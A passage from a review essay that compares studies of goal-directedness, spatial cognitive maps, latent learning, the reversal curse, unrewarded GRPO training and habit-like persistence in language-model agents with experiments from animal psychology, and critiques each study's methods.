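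Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The behavior slightly resembles a habit, since the agent pursues something of no current use, but the experiment did not test outcome devaluation, because nobody had trained the agent to fetch keys in these grids and then made the keys worthless. The system prompt also explained what the key symbol meant, which may have led the agent to treat keys as important.

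### Goal-directedness as a share of ability

When the agent goes wrong in a large maze, it may be pursuing the goal as well as it can but lack the skill to find the route. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from pursuit of the goal. They define goal-directedness as the share of its relevant ability that a model applies to the goal it has been given:

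goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, and choosing blocks at random gives 15 centimeters on average. If the model measures well enough to reach 18 centimeters but builds only 17, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Another model that measures poorly and can reach only 16 centimeters scores 1 if it builds 16, although its tower is shorter.

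To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately. In the tower task, for example, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every measurement was noisy. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, then used its errors to simulate the towers it could have built. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia text added.

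Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained below what its measuring skill would have allowed.

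A low score may have causes other than weak pursuit of the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The method also depends on a model using its full ability on the small tasks and understanding how they fit into the large one.

This sense of "goal-directed" differs from the one in animal psychology, which rests on the belief and desire criteria. A rat that presses a lever tirelessly from habit could earn as much food as its abilities allow, and so score 1 on the formula, but fail the desire criterion because it keeps pressing after the food is spoiled. A rat that presses halfheartedly but stops when the food is spoiled would get a low score and still meet that criterion. The formula measures how fully a model pursues a goal and was not designed to detect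 whether the model would respond if the goal lost its value.

### What the probes found in the grid agent

Arghal and colleagues approached the problem of skill differently, by asking whether the agent's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the agent's internal representation of it. To recover that representation, they trained probes, which are small separate networks that predict something about the task from a model's internal activity. The probes took that activity and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether the square was a wall, open, the agent's position or the goal.

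Before the model began its written reasoning, the better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, peaking at 75.7% on 11-by-11 grids. A simpler probe that could detect only linear patterns reached 39.1% on those grids. The recovered maps were blurred and often marked several neighboring squares as the goal or the agent, but the best guess was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. Walls were much harder to recover than the goal or the agent.

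On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were among the best moves on its recovered map. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. The researchers take this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

That figure should be treated with some caution because two of the four possible moves on a fairly open grid often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes look right on a blurred map by accident. The real grid also accounted for more of the agent's moves overall than the recovered map did when the researchers used only the most likely position for the agent and for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the recovered maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but a looser criterion makes a match easier.

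After the model had finished reasoning, the accuracy of the maps recovered by the probes fell from about 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to predict. A probe that predicted the next ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5% of the time using activity from before reasoning and 66.5% using activity from after it. For sequences of five or more moves, predictions from the activity before reasoning were more accurate. They got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the grid and a rough longer plan toward the immediate choice.

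A probe can find information that a model does not use. When the researchers replaced part of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, its choices changed only if they replaced it in every layer at once. This is weaker evidence of use than Beckmann and colleagues obtained for the taxi network, which they could redirect by editing a single layer. The agent could also reread the grid in its prompt, so the loss of map information after reasoning does not mean it had lost track of the layout. Because the prompt supplied the map, the probes do not show that the model could form one through exploration.

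### Writing out the map before moving

A model can also map a grid in writing. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on 50,000 grids of up to 10 by 10 squares, then tested it on 3,000 grids of up to 20 by 20. The model received each grid as text listing its size and the positions of the start, the goal and the obstacles. Each grid had exactly one valid route.

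One version of the model learned to give the route immediately. Another learned to trace the route backward from the goal first, which is closer to ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The version with a "cognitive map" learned to write out a search, listing the possible moves from each square and where each would lead until it reached the goal. It then retraced its steps to extract the route. Some variants of this version also marked dead ends.

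When the model had to produce the whole route at once, the first two versions failed on grids larger than those in training. The versions that wrote out a search still solved many of them, though less reliably as the grids became harder. The training grids went up to level 15 on the researchers' complexity scale, and these versions solved more than 40% of problems at level 25. They also solved more than 20% of problems that required about 1,200 tokens, roughly twice the longest in training. Kim and colleagues report that prompting the model for such a map was not enough and that the model needed special training.

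The model learned to write out a search procedure as much as a map. It works out where each possible move leads, which is close to the definition of model-based control. Researchers can read these steps directly, whereas in most experiments they have to infer them from choices. But the training examples spelled out the procedure, so the result does not show that a model would develop it from experience with mazes. Like MAP's success with GPT-4, the result suggests that models of that period failed at long routes partly because they did not search systematically.

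### Shortcuts and obstacle courses from the animal laboratory

In the grid studies, the model could see or read the whole layout. In SPACE, a set of tests from Apple, the model instead takes a guided tour and has to assemble the layout from a series of partial views, then navigate in the same environment. The tests, presented in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024), use ten layouts based on earlier experiments, including Tolman's, with animals, people and artificial agents.

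In the route retracing test, the tour takes the shortest way from the start to the goal, and the model has to repeat it. In the shortcut discovery test, the tour wanders, and the model has to find a more direct way that it has never seen. A learner that remembers only a sequence of turns should be able to retrace a route but not find a shortcut, while a learner with a cognitive map should be able to do both.

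The models saw the environment as a forward-facing camera view, an image of a small map around their position, or a similar map made of text characters. The score is the success rate with a penalty for taking a longer path than necessary, so 100 means taking the shortest path every time. Moving at random scored 0.

| View of the environment | Model | Route retracing | Shortcut discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
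| Camera | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Camera | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Local map, image | GPT-4o | 23.6 | 25.9 |
| Local map, image | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| Local map, text | GPT-4o | 27.5 | 26.6 |
| Local map, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o did badly at both retracing routes and finding shortcuts, so its similar scores on the two tasks are not evidence of a cognitive map. If a model cannot repeat a route it has just seen, its failure to find a shortcut does not show whether it remembered turns or places. Memory was not the only difficulty, because GPT-4o reached the goal in only 21.5% of mazes in a separate SPACE test where the entire maze was visible as text. Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that spatial cognition had not yet emerged in the leading models. These models are from 2024, so their scores are a historical baseline and not an estimate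 of what current systems can do.

The Animal-AI environment gives the model a body in a simulated three-dimensional arena. Its tests imitate laboratory tasks for animals, such as getting around a wall to reach food or remembering where food disappeared from view. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave 40 of these tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models saw an image, wrote a short script such as "turn 90 degrees and go forward 10 units", and saw another image.

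The researchers compared the models with 59 children aged 6 to 10 and with the ten best entries from a 2019 competition for artificial agents. The models passed some tests in the two easiest of the ten levels, which involve going to food and choosing between rewards, but only occasional tests in the harder levels. The children did better at every level, though the difference was less clear at some levels where the models scored very low. A worked example with pictures made no notable difference.

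Some of these failures had little to do with understanding space. A model that turned halfway around received no image until the turn was complete, so it could miss food it had passed on the way. Models often missed a target narrowly and then had to turn back. They were also limited to 30 scripts per test, while the children could adjust their movements continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the task itself.

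Better scores in such an arena would show that a model can explore and reach goals in unfamiliar places, but not how it does so. An agent can reach food by planning a path, by following a general rule such as "go around walls", or by trying different moves until something works. The competition entrants had trained in the environment, and no language model outscored the best of them, but this does not show that the entrants planned more. To test whether an agent plans, an experimenter would have to run a transition revaluation in the arena.

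## Latent learning in the weights of language models

Most of the agents in the grid and arena tests could see their surroundings or read about them in the context. A model can also use knowledge stored in its weights during training, but researchers disagree about whether models learn anything in training that the current task does not require. Lampinen and colleagues argue that they usually don't, at least not in a form they can use later. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* that language models do show the latent learning Tolman described.

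Lampinen and colleagues test whether a model can use old information for a new purpose, whereas Xiong and colleagues test whether a model improves at a task by practicing it without feedback.

### Facts that work in only one direction

The reversal curse, named in work Lukas Berglund and colleagues published in 2024, is the failure of a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" to say who taught Aristotle. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the failure to next-word prediction. A language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so the sentence trains it to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato" but never "Plato" after "Aristotle". *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which the weights that would lead from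 the second name back to the first are still zero after training on forward facts alone.

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. They write x for the information a model reads, t for the task and f(x, t) for the correct response. Here x is the sentence saying that Plato taught Aristotle, t is the question "Who did Plato teach?" and f(x, t) is "Aristotle". A different task, t′, asks who taught Aristotle, and its answer also follows from x. If the model trains on x together with t, and learns from other facts how to do tasks like t′, they predict that its weights will hold the answer to t but generally not the answer to t′.

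| Question | Is the sentence in the context? | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Correct |
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Usually wrong |

A model can reverse a fact if, with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" in context, it can answer both "Whom did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" If it can also answer the first question from memory, it has stored the fact. Failing to answer the second from memory therefore means that the model cannot apply its ability to reverse facts to the one it has stored.

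The same scheme applies to a maze, where x is the record of what an agent has seen, t is a goal such as "go to the blue pyramid", and t′ is another object the agent passed on the way.

### The same information back in the context

To test the prediction, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts. One set covered 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a reverse, such as "contains" and "is a subset of". The training data included 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals. The models had ample opportunity to learn that the relations were reversible, but they scored close to zero on the 200 reversals the researchers had left out.

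Another experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols. Training included every codebook's full definition and practice at encoding messages with it. For some codebooks, the practice messages left out certain symbols. The models could recite these symbols' definitions from memory and could encode messages with them when the definition was in the context. When the definition wasn't in the context, they again scored close to zero. So a model can store information and still be unable to use it for a task it has learned.

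The model did very well on the missing reversals and symbols when the researchers put at least one relevant document from its training data in the context, mixed with irrelevant ones. They call this "oracle retrieval" because they chose the relevant document themselves instead of having the model find it. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did training on larger batches of examples.

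When the sentence is in the context, the network can process it together with the question and infer the answer. Otherwise, it has no sentence to refer to and relies on a learned tendency to produce certain words after certain cues. Training never connected the cue in the reversed question to the answer.

The model also has to learn how to use a retrieved document. An eighth of the training examples for the reversal task stated a fact and its reverse together, which taught the model to work out one from the other. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these examples, a model with retrieval scored about 12% on the missing reversals. After a similar change to the codebook task, it scored about 6%.

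### Objects that the agent only passed

The maze experiment is closest to the work with rats. Each maze contained 20 objects. The agents trained to reach 15 of them and only passed the other 5, which differed from maze to maze. They could see the 5-by-5 square of positions around them. One agent learned by reinforcement learning from images of 3,072 mazes. Another learned to imitate the best routes through 100 smaller mazes made of text characters.

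Both agents were much better at reaching the 15 trained objects, even from new starting positions, than the 5 they had only passed. Retrieving earlier episodes from the same maze significantly improved their results on the untrained objects, but those results remained well below the ones for trained objects. Without retrieval, the agents still reached some untrained objects because they could find them by searching the maze.

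A successor learner can pass latent-learning tests without planning, so an inability to plan does not explain the failure. If the agent had usable predictions of where its routes led, it could have headed for a familiar object whose route passed the new goal. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the reinforcement-learning agent to reconstruct everything it saw, so its training did not allow it to ignore the other objects.

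The imitating agent may have failed partly because it learned only from the best routes. The Manhattan taxi networks trained on shortest routes also performed badly when they had to leave those routes. Random walks would show the agent more of the connections between rooms. This explanation applies less easily to the reinforcement-learning agent, which chose its own moves during training.

Retrieval also made the task easier than finding an object from a remembered map. The researchers gave the imitating agent only episodes that included the target object and started at or near the agent's current position, so it could follow one until the object came into view. This shows that old experience becomes useful when it is put back into the context, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can combine several old routes into a new one.

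### What the weights can support

Lampinen and colleagues found that training can sometimes generalize without retrieval. In a further experiment with invented categories, their model did fairly well on reversals when similar items shared many properties. If most birds in the data have wings, a model can guess that a new bird has wings without drawing a logical conclusion. The model's scores fell when the researchers made such guesses less useful.

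Models can also combine the connections in a memorized graph into new routes. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) reports that transformers trained on paths of three to five steps produced accurate paths of more than ten steps. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes other successes with graphs stored in the weights, but for its large graphs, the training data had to include each connection in both directions. The direction of training therefore matters for routes as well as for facts.

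Changing the training method can also reduce the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in words hidden from a fact using the words on both sides. On a set of facts about fictional celebrities, this raised accuracy on unseen reversals from near zero to 86.4% in one model and 45.0% in another. When they never hid the name that came first in a fact, accuracy fell to 0% in both models. The models succeeded only if training had required them to produce that name from the rest of the sentence, which is nearly the same task as the test.

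Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and its reverse, and found little sign of a shared representation. They tested only for linear relationships, so a nonlinear one could exist. Still, the result suggests that this kind of training adds the missing answer to the weights without making the original memory more flexible.

### Reasoning as a way of remembering

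A model that reasons before it answers can retrieve some information for itself by writing what it remembers into its context. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They first trained it on documents about invented categories, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning to facts the documents implied but never stated. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded has to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded.

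With this training, the model did about as well on such two-step conclusions as a model with all the documents in its context. It did comparably well on a second set of categories it had never practiced reasoning about. Adding the implied facts to the training documents worked only for the categories those facts covered and had no measurable benefit for the second set.

Pure reversals remained difficult because no chain of other facts led to the answer. On the fictional celebrities, the model improved by guessing and checking. When asked which person was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled names one at a time, along with each person's description, and compared the description with the question. This uses every fact in the direction the model learned it. The model did better than it could without reasoning, even with 16 attempts, but its checks were often unreliable and it performed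 well below a model with the documents in context.

These results narrow the claim by Lampinen and colleagues. A reasoning model can use more of what is in its weights than it can when it must answer immediately, so a test that allows no reasoning may underestimate it. But the model needed training to search its memory in this way, and Chaudhry and colleagues tested it on facts, not mazes, whereas an agent looking for an object it once passed would have to recall a sequence of positions and turns. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) also found that models recall facts better from their current activity than from their weights, although they did best with both on one composite task.

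### Training without rewards

Xiong and colleagues started with models that could already do the task to some extent. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then calculates an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

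If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others has about −0.6. Training makes the words in the correct answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change a word's probability too much at once, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the model before training.

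In the unrewarded phase, nobody checked the answers, and the researchers gave every answer an advantage of 1, which treats it as a success. They reasoned that without rewards, all answers should count equally. But an advantage of 0 would also treat them equally, and it is closer to what the formula implies, since an answer with the same reward as the rest of its group is average. With an advantage of 0, the model would learn nothing from its answers.

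Six models went through this phase on math problems and then trained with rewards for correct answers. The table gives their average percentage scores on six math tests.

| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded phase | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
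| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards and scored slightly higher after both phases than after rewarded training alone. Xiong and colleagues compare this with the rats' improvement once food appeared.

The final differences are small, and a few test problems can account for some of them. Llama-3.1-8B's 0.7-point lead depends on AIME24, a test with only 30 problems, where its score rose from four correct answers to six (13.3% to 20.0%). Without that test, the model rewarded throughout would be slightly ahead. The same is true of Llama-3.2-3B. The table also shows each model's best average during training, which favors a model that had more chances to reach a high score. Xiong and colleagues list 500 training steps for both kinds of training and don't say that they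 matched the totals. If the two-phase models completed both phases, they had twice as much training.

The results were less consistent on graphical user interfaces, where a model has to click, type or scroll. On GUI-Odyssey, a collection of tasks on mobile devices, the smaller of two models chose the right type of action 67.3% of the time after the unrewarded phase, up from 38.3%. But the share of steps it got completely right rose only from 27.3% to 31.4%, and the larger model's share fell from 34.5% to 33.4%. After both phases, both models got 41.4% of steps right, compared with 34.8% and 38.3% after rewarded training alone.

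### Where the improvement could come from

The gains without rewards are harder to dismiss, especially in the Llama models, but they need not reflect new knowledge. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes sharpening, in which training shifts a model toward the answers to which it already assigns the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of several wrong answers less often. If training makes it give its most common answer 90% of the time, its score on that problem more than doubles, although it has learned no new math.

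However, an advantage of 1 does not guarantee sharpening. If a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, each A in the sample pushes it toward A with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and each B pushes it toward B with a strength of 0.8. The pushes cancel on average because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.8. In a small sample they don't cancel exactly, and an answer that happens to come up more often than expected becomes more likely to come up again. Over hundreds of steps, this can make the model's answers less varied.

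Another possible cause is that the GRPO formula that Xiong and colleagues use divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so each word in a short answer has more effect on the update. When all advantages are 1, the first update on a batch has the same average effect as giving each answer a reward of 1 divided by its length. The "unrewarded" phase may therefore reward short answers, which could raise scores if a model had been rambling or reaching the length limit.

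Llama-3.1-8B's scores also suggest that its results before training understated its math ability. More than half of its gain came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where its score rose from 23.0% to 64.4%. Before training, it scored about half as high on this test as the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which got 45.6%. It may have been able to solve many of the problems but given its answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognize.

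Other researchers have reported gains from rewards that carry no information about correctness, though some have found no consistent gain. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards greatly improved the math scores of Qwen-Math models in one experiment, but researchers disagree about the reason. Some suspect that the models had seen the test problems in training, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) raises the same concern. Others point to clipping, which lets a word with a probability of 50% gain far more in absolute terms than a word with a probability of 1%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping has no effect while the old and new models are identical, so this explanation requires several updates on the same batch. Contamination in Qwen models would not explain why Xiong and colleagues found the largest gains in Llama models.

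### The improvement theorem

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that training with an advantage of 1 improves a model. They assume that the words whose probability rose most from the reference model to the model that wrote the answers are the most useful. Under this assumption, the updated model is at least as good as the reference.

The assumption implies that the model writing the answers has already improved, which is most of what the theorem concludes. Suppose the model can choose between a useful word and a useless one. The reference model picks the useful word 50% of the time, and the model that wrote the answers picks it 80% of the time. If clipping allows probabilities to rise by up to 20%, the theorem's formula gives the updated model a probability of 76%, which is better than the reference but worse than the model that wrote the answers. The proof also includes the claim that,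 for tasks with a fixed set of actions, the updated model improves on the model that wrote the answers. This example contradicts that claim.

At the start of training, the reference model and the model that writes the answers are normally the same, so the formula leaves all probabilities unchanged. The proof also drops the division by answer length as a constant, although length varies between answers and the division is one of the few parts of the method that could push the model in a consistent direction. The theorem therefore does not explain the measured gains.

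### Practice or latent learning

Even if the gains are real, they differ from what Blodgett observed, because the maze gave his rats new information. In the unrewarded phase, a model writes answers to each question and trains on those answers. It gets no feedback on whether an answer is right or where an action leads, so whatever improves its score must already have been in its weights or in the questions.

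The later reward also doesn't give the models a new goal. They practice math problems and then earn rewards for solving math problems, while the agents in the maze experiment by Lampinen and colleagues had to reach objects that had never been their goal. Blodgett's rats improved within about a day of finding food, but the scores from Xiong and colleagues show only how well the models eventually performed, not whether the unrewarded phase helped them learn faster once rewards began.

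Xiong and colleagues could reply that this definition is too narrow. They describe the unrewarded phase as a time when a model organizes task-relevant knowledge, and a rat in a maze also draws on abilities it had before. Sharpening may itself bring out knowledge that a model has but rarely uses. They could also point out that all six language models in the math experiment improved in both comparisons. They acknowledge testing only GRPO, models of up to 8 billion parameters, and two kinds of task.

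This reply defends the claim that models can improve without being told which answers are correct. It does not show that they learned the layout of an environment or stored information for later use. The results do not contradict those of Lampinen and colleagues, because a model could get better at familiar problems through practice and still fail to reach an object it had only passed.

Simple controls would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the practice. The researchers could replace the unrewarded phase with an equally long one on unrelated questions, or reward only short or correctly formatted answers. They could also give each model many attempts at every problem. Pure sharpening should raise the score on a single attempt but not the share of problems the model solves at least once in, say, 100 attempts.

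A test for latent learning needs an environment that the model has never encountered. A model could explore an invented maze without a goal, and it would have to be trained on what it saw after each move as well as on the moves. A second model would explore a different maze for the same number of steps. The experimenter would then clear both contexts and reward both models for reaching an object in the first maze that had never been a goal. If the first model reached the object sooner or learned the route in fewer rewarded trials, it would have learned something about that maze before it was rewarded. If both did equally well, the exploration would have given them only general practice.

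## Outcome devaluation and habit-like persistence in language-model agents

No study appears to have trained a language model by reward, made the reward worthless, and then tested the model without feedback. Psychologists have used this test since the early 1980s to tell habits from goal-directed actions. Without it, nobody knows whether reward training gives language models habits in the psychologists' sense.

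Some studies have trained language models to seek a reward, which is the first step of a devaluation test. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to walk through grid mazes. Emojis marked the squares. One emoji earned a reward, another brought a penalty, and a third brought a small penalty with every step. The model read which emojis lay to its north, east, south and west, then answered with a direction. Han and colleagues wanted to know how the model represents success and failure. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) compares the model before and after such training to study a related question. To turn the maze into a devaluation test, an experimenter would have to make the rewarding emoji worthless after training and see whether the model still walked to it.

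Another experiment comes closer to the second test of goal-directed action, which changes the link between an action and its outcome. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) describe it in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, drawing on an earlier preprint by Schulz. In each of 16 pairs, two identical copies of a small language model performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. However, the experiment did not test whether a model would stop performing an action it had already learned once that action no longer affected its rewards.

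### What the model reads and what it has to remember

Suppose an agent can press button A for silver coins or button B for gold coins, and silver then becomes worthless. The table shows three procedures that are easy to confuse.

| Procedure | How the model knows that A pays silver | How it finds out that silver is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement in the prompt | Reads it in the prompt | Reads it in the prompt |
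| Changed rewards within one context | Rereads the record of its own presses | Sees new results after its presses |
| Devaluation after training the weights | Remembers it from training | Learns it away from the buttons, from an announcement or further training |

When the prompt supplies all the information the task needs, as in CogEval's reward revaluation, the model only has to connect two sentences. A correct answer shows little more than that the model read and applied the instruction. The model has never earned anything by pressing button A, so it has no trained response that could have become a habit. A wrong answer is therefore not evidence of habit, and misreading the prompt would explain it.

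Changing rewards within one context gives the model feedback, as in the two-step task. A learner that only drops actions that are no longer rewarded would also adapt. Experimenters withhold the food when they test rats to rule out this explanation.

Training can give a model a response that persists after it stops being useful. In a fair test of this, the prompt must not mention which button pays silver coins, and the model must not see what its presses earn. The experimenter can still announce the devaluation, but only by describing the coins. To act on "silver coins are now worthless", the model has to combine that sentence with what it learned in training, that button A pays silver. If the announcement said that button A was now useless, the model could avoid the button without knowing what it pays.

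Even in this version, a model might keep pressing button A because it fails to connect the announcement with its stored knowledge, rather than because pressing it has become a habit. Lampinen and colleagues found that language models often cannot use a fact from training for a new purpose.

### A proposed experiment with identical copies

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that could separate some of these explanations. It builds on a study of obsessive-compulsive disorder by Gillan and colleagues, in which patients learned rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did. After the experimenters announced that some outcomes were worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy participants did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

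One explanation is weak goal-directed control, which in a machine would mean a poor internal record of which response earns which outcome. The other is excess habit, in which the pathway from a cue to a response has become too strong. The experiment would test both in an agent:

1. Researchers make identical copies of the agent and reward them for responding to cues. They train one copy briefly and another at length.
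2. They devalue an outcome, either by announcing it or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase.
3. They test the copies without feedback and also test whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome.
4. They silence the cue-to-response pathway and repeat the test.

Another copy gets no training and instead reads a description of the training history. If this copy also keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading the description.

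The table gives the predictions of Schulz and Scheuber for an agent that keeps responding after devaluation.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | Similar insensitivity after both | Insensitivity only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | Does not restore sensitivity | Restores sensitivity |

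An agent with excess habit could report that button A gives silver and that silver is worthless, yet still press A when the usual cue appears. Silencing the pathway from the cue to the response should stop the pressing. An agent with weak goal-directed control could not reliably predict what button A gives, so removing the habit would not help it choose.

Silencing works only if researchers can tell the agent's goal-directed components from its habit components. Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current architectures rarely allow this, because their representations are entangled. If the same parts of a network help recognize a cue, recall its outcome and choose a response, switching them off would disrupt all three. Researchers would then have to rely on behavior, which Schulz and Scheuber consider less informative because a model can reproduce descriptions of habits from its training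 text.

The knowledge test also needs careful wording. Because of the reversal curse, a model that has learned that button A leads to silver may be unable to say which button leads to silver. To stop pressing A, it only needs to know what A leads to. Researchers should therefore ask what each button leads to, or a model could seem to lack the knowledge it needs for the choice.

Silent devaluation is also hard to arrange. A rat tastes its food, but a model trained by reinforcement learning usually doesn't see its reward, which is a number the training program uses to adjust the weights. The outcome therefore has to be something the model sees, such as a message that it has received a silver coin.

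Setting the silver coin's reward to zero might still teach the model nothing. In GRPO, for example, if all the answers in a group earn zero, none becomes more or less likely. The separate phase would need a contrast, such as a direct choice between a silver coin that earns nothing and a gold coin that earns a reward. It would also have to leave out button A. Otherwise, training could directly make the model less likely to press the button, and the experimenter could not tell whether the model had learned anything about the silver coin.

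Long training can also damage other abilities. If the copy with more training ignores the announcement about silver, it may have become worse at following announcements in general. Schulz and Scheuber say researchers should rule out general damage, among other explanations, by testing unrelated abilities. For instance, an experimenter could check whether both copies still follow an unrelated instruction.

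Schulz and Scheuber cite GPT-3's choices in the two-step task as evidence that language-model agents can learn in a goal-directed way. But GPT-3 had the record of the whole game in its prompt, so its choices are weak evidence of what a model would do after reward training changed its weights.

### Tools that silently stop working

The closest existing experiment tests whether agents abandon a routine that no longer works. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In the main version, agents arranged meetings and had three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All the tools took the same inputs and had neutral descriptions, but only one group worked at any time. Tools in the other two groups returned a bare failure notice.

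Runs lasted up to 90 turns. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: group A worked again, group B kept working, or group C worked for the first time. After turn 65, Ye split the two sessions in which the working group had changed into three again. The agents kept their full history in context and received no warning when the working group changed.

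The table shows how four models did in turns 41 to 65, with 16 runs per model. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working tool, used the required supporting tools and took no forbidden action. The last column gives the share of turns in which the agent called no tool from group C, the only group that worked.

| Model | Completed, B keeps working | Completed, A works again | Completed, C starts working | Turns without C |
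|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

All four models did worse when they needed group C than when they could return to group A. Their records contained successes with A but none with C, so part of the difficulty was trying something that had never worked. In a smaller replication with six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of the turns after the switch to C.

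Missing group C indicates persistence only if the agent had settled on group B. Ye counted a run as settled if at least 80% of the relevant calls in turns 36 to 40 went to B. DeepSeek settled on B in 12 runs and Gemini in 10, but GPT-5.5 and MiMo did so in only two each. After settling on B, DeepSeek and Gemini went back to it in nearly every turn where they missed C. MiMo often failed without having settled on any group.

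In one of DeepSeek's runs, the agent started with group A and stayed with it through both changes. At turn 41 it called two tools from A, noted that all had failed, and drafted the message with times from a tool for comparing time zones. It repeated this routine for the rest of the 25-turn period. Since it could still produce a draft without a working tool, it may have had less reason to search than Ye's completion score suggests.

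GPT-5.5, by contrast, usually found the working group but kept calling other groups too. This lowered its "set-shifting accuracy", the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls one working tool and one broken tool scores 0.5 after one change and 0.25 after two, even if it completes every task. A low score can therefore reflect caution as well as persistence.

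Ye also tried a prompt that told agents to reuse the last successful tool and switch groups after a failure. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, but Gemini's went up only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore switch, but usually didn't do so cleanly without the instruction. Because the prompt stated the winning strategy, the improvement does not show that they could have worked it out themselves. A clearer error message, saying that a tool was temporarily unavailable, barely changed accuracy for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek in a handful of runs.

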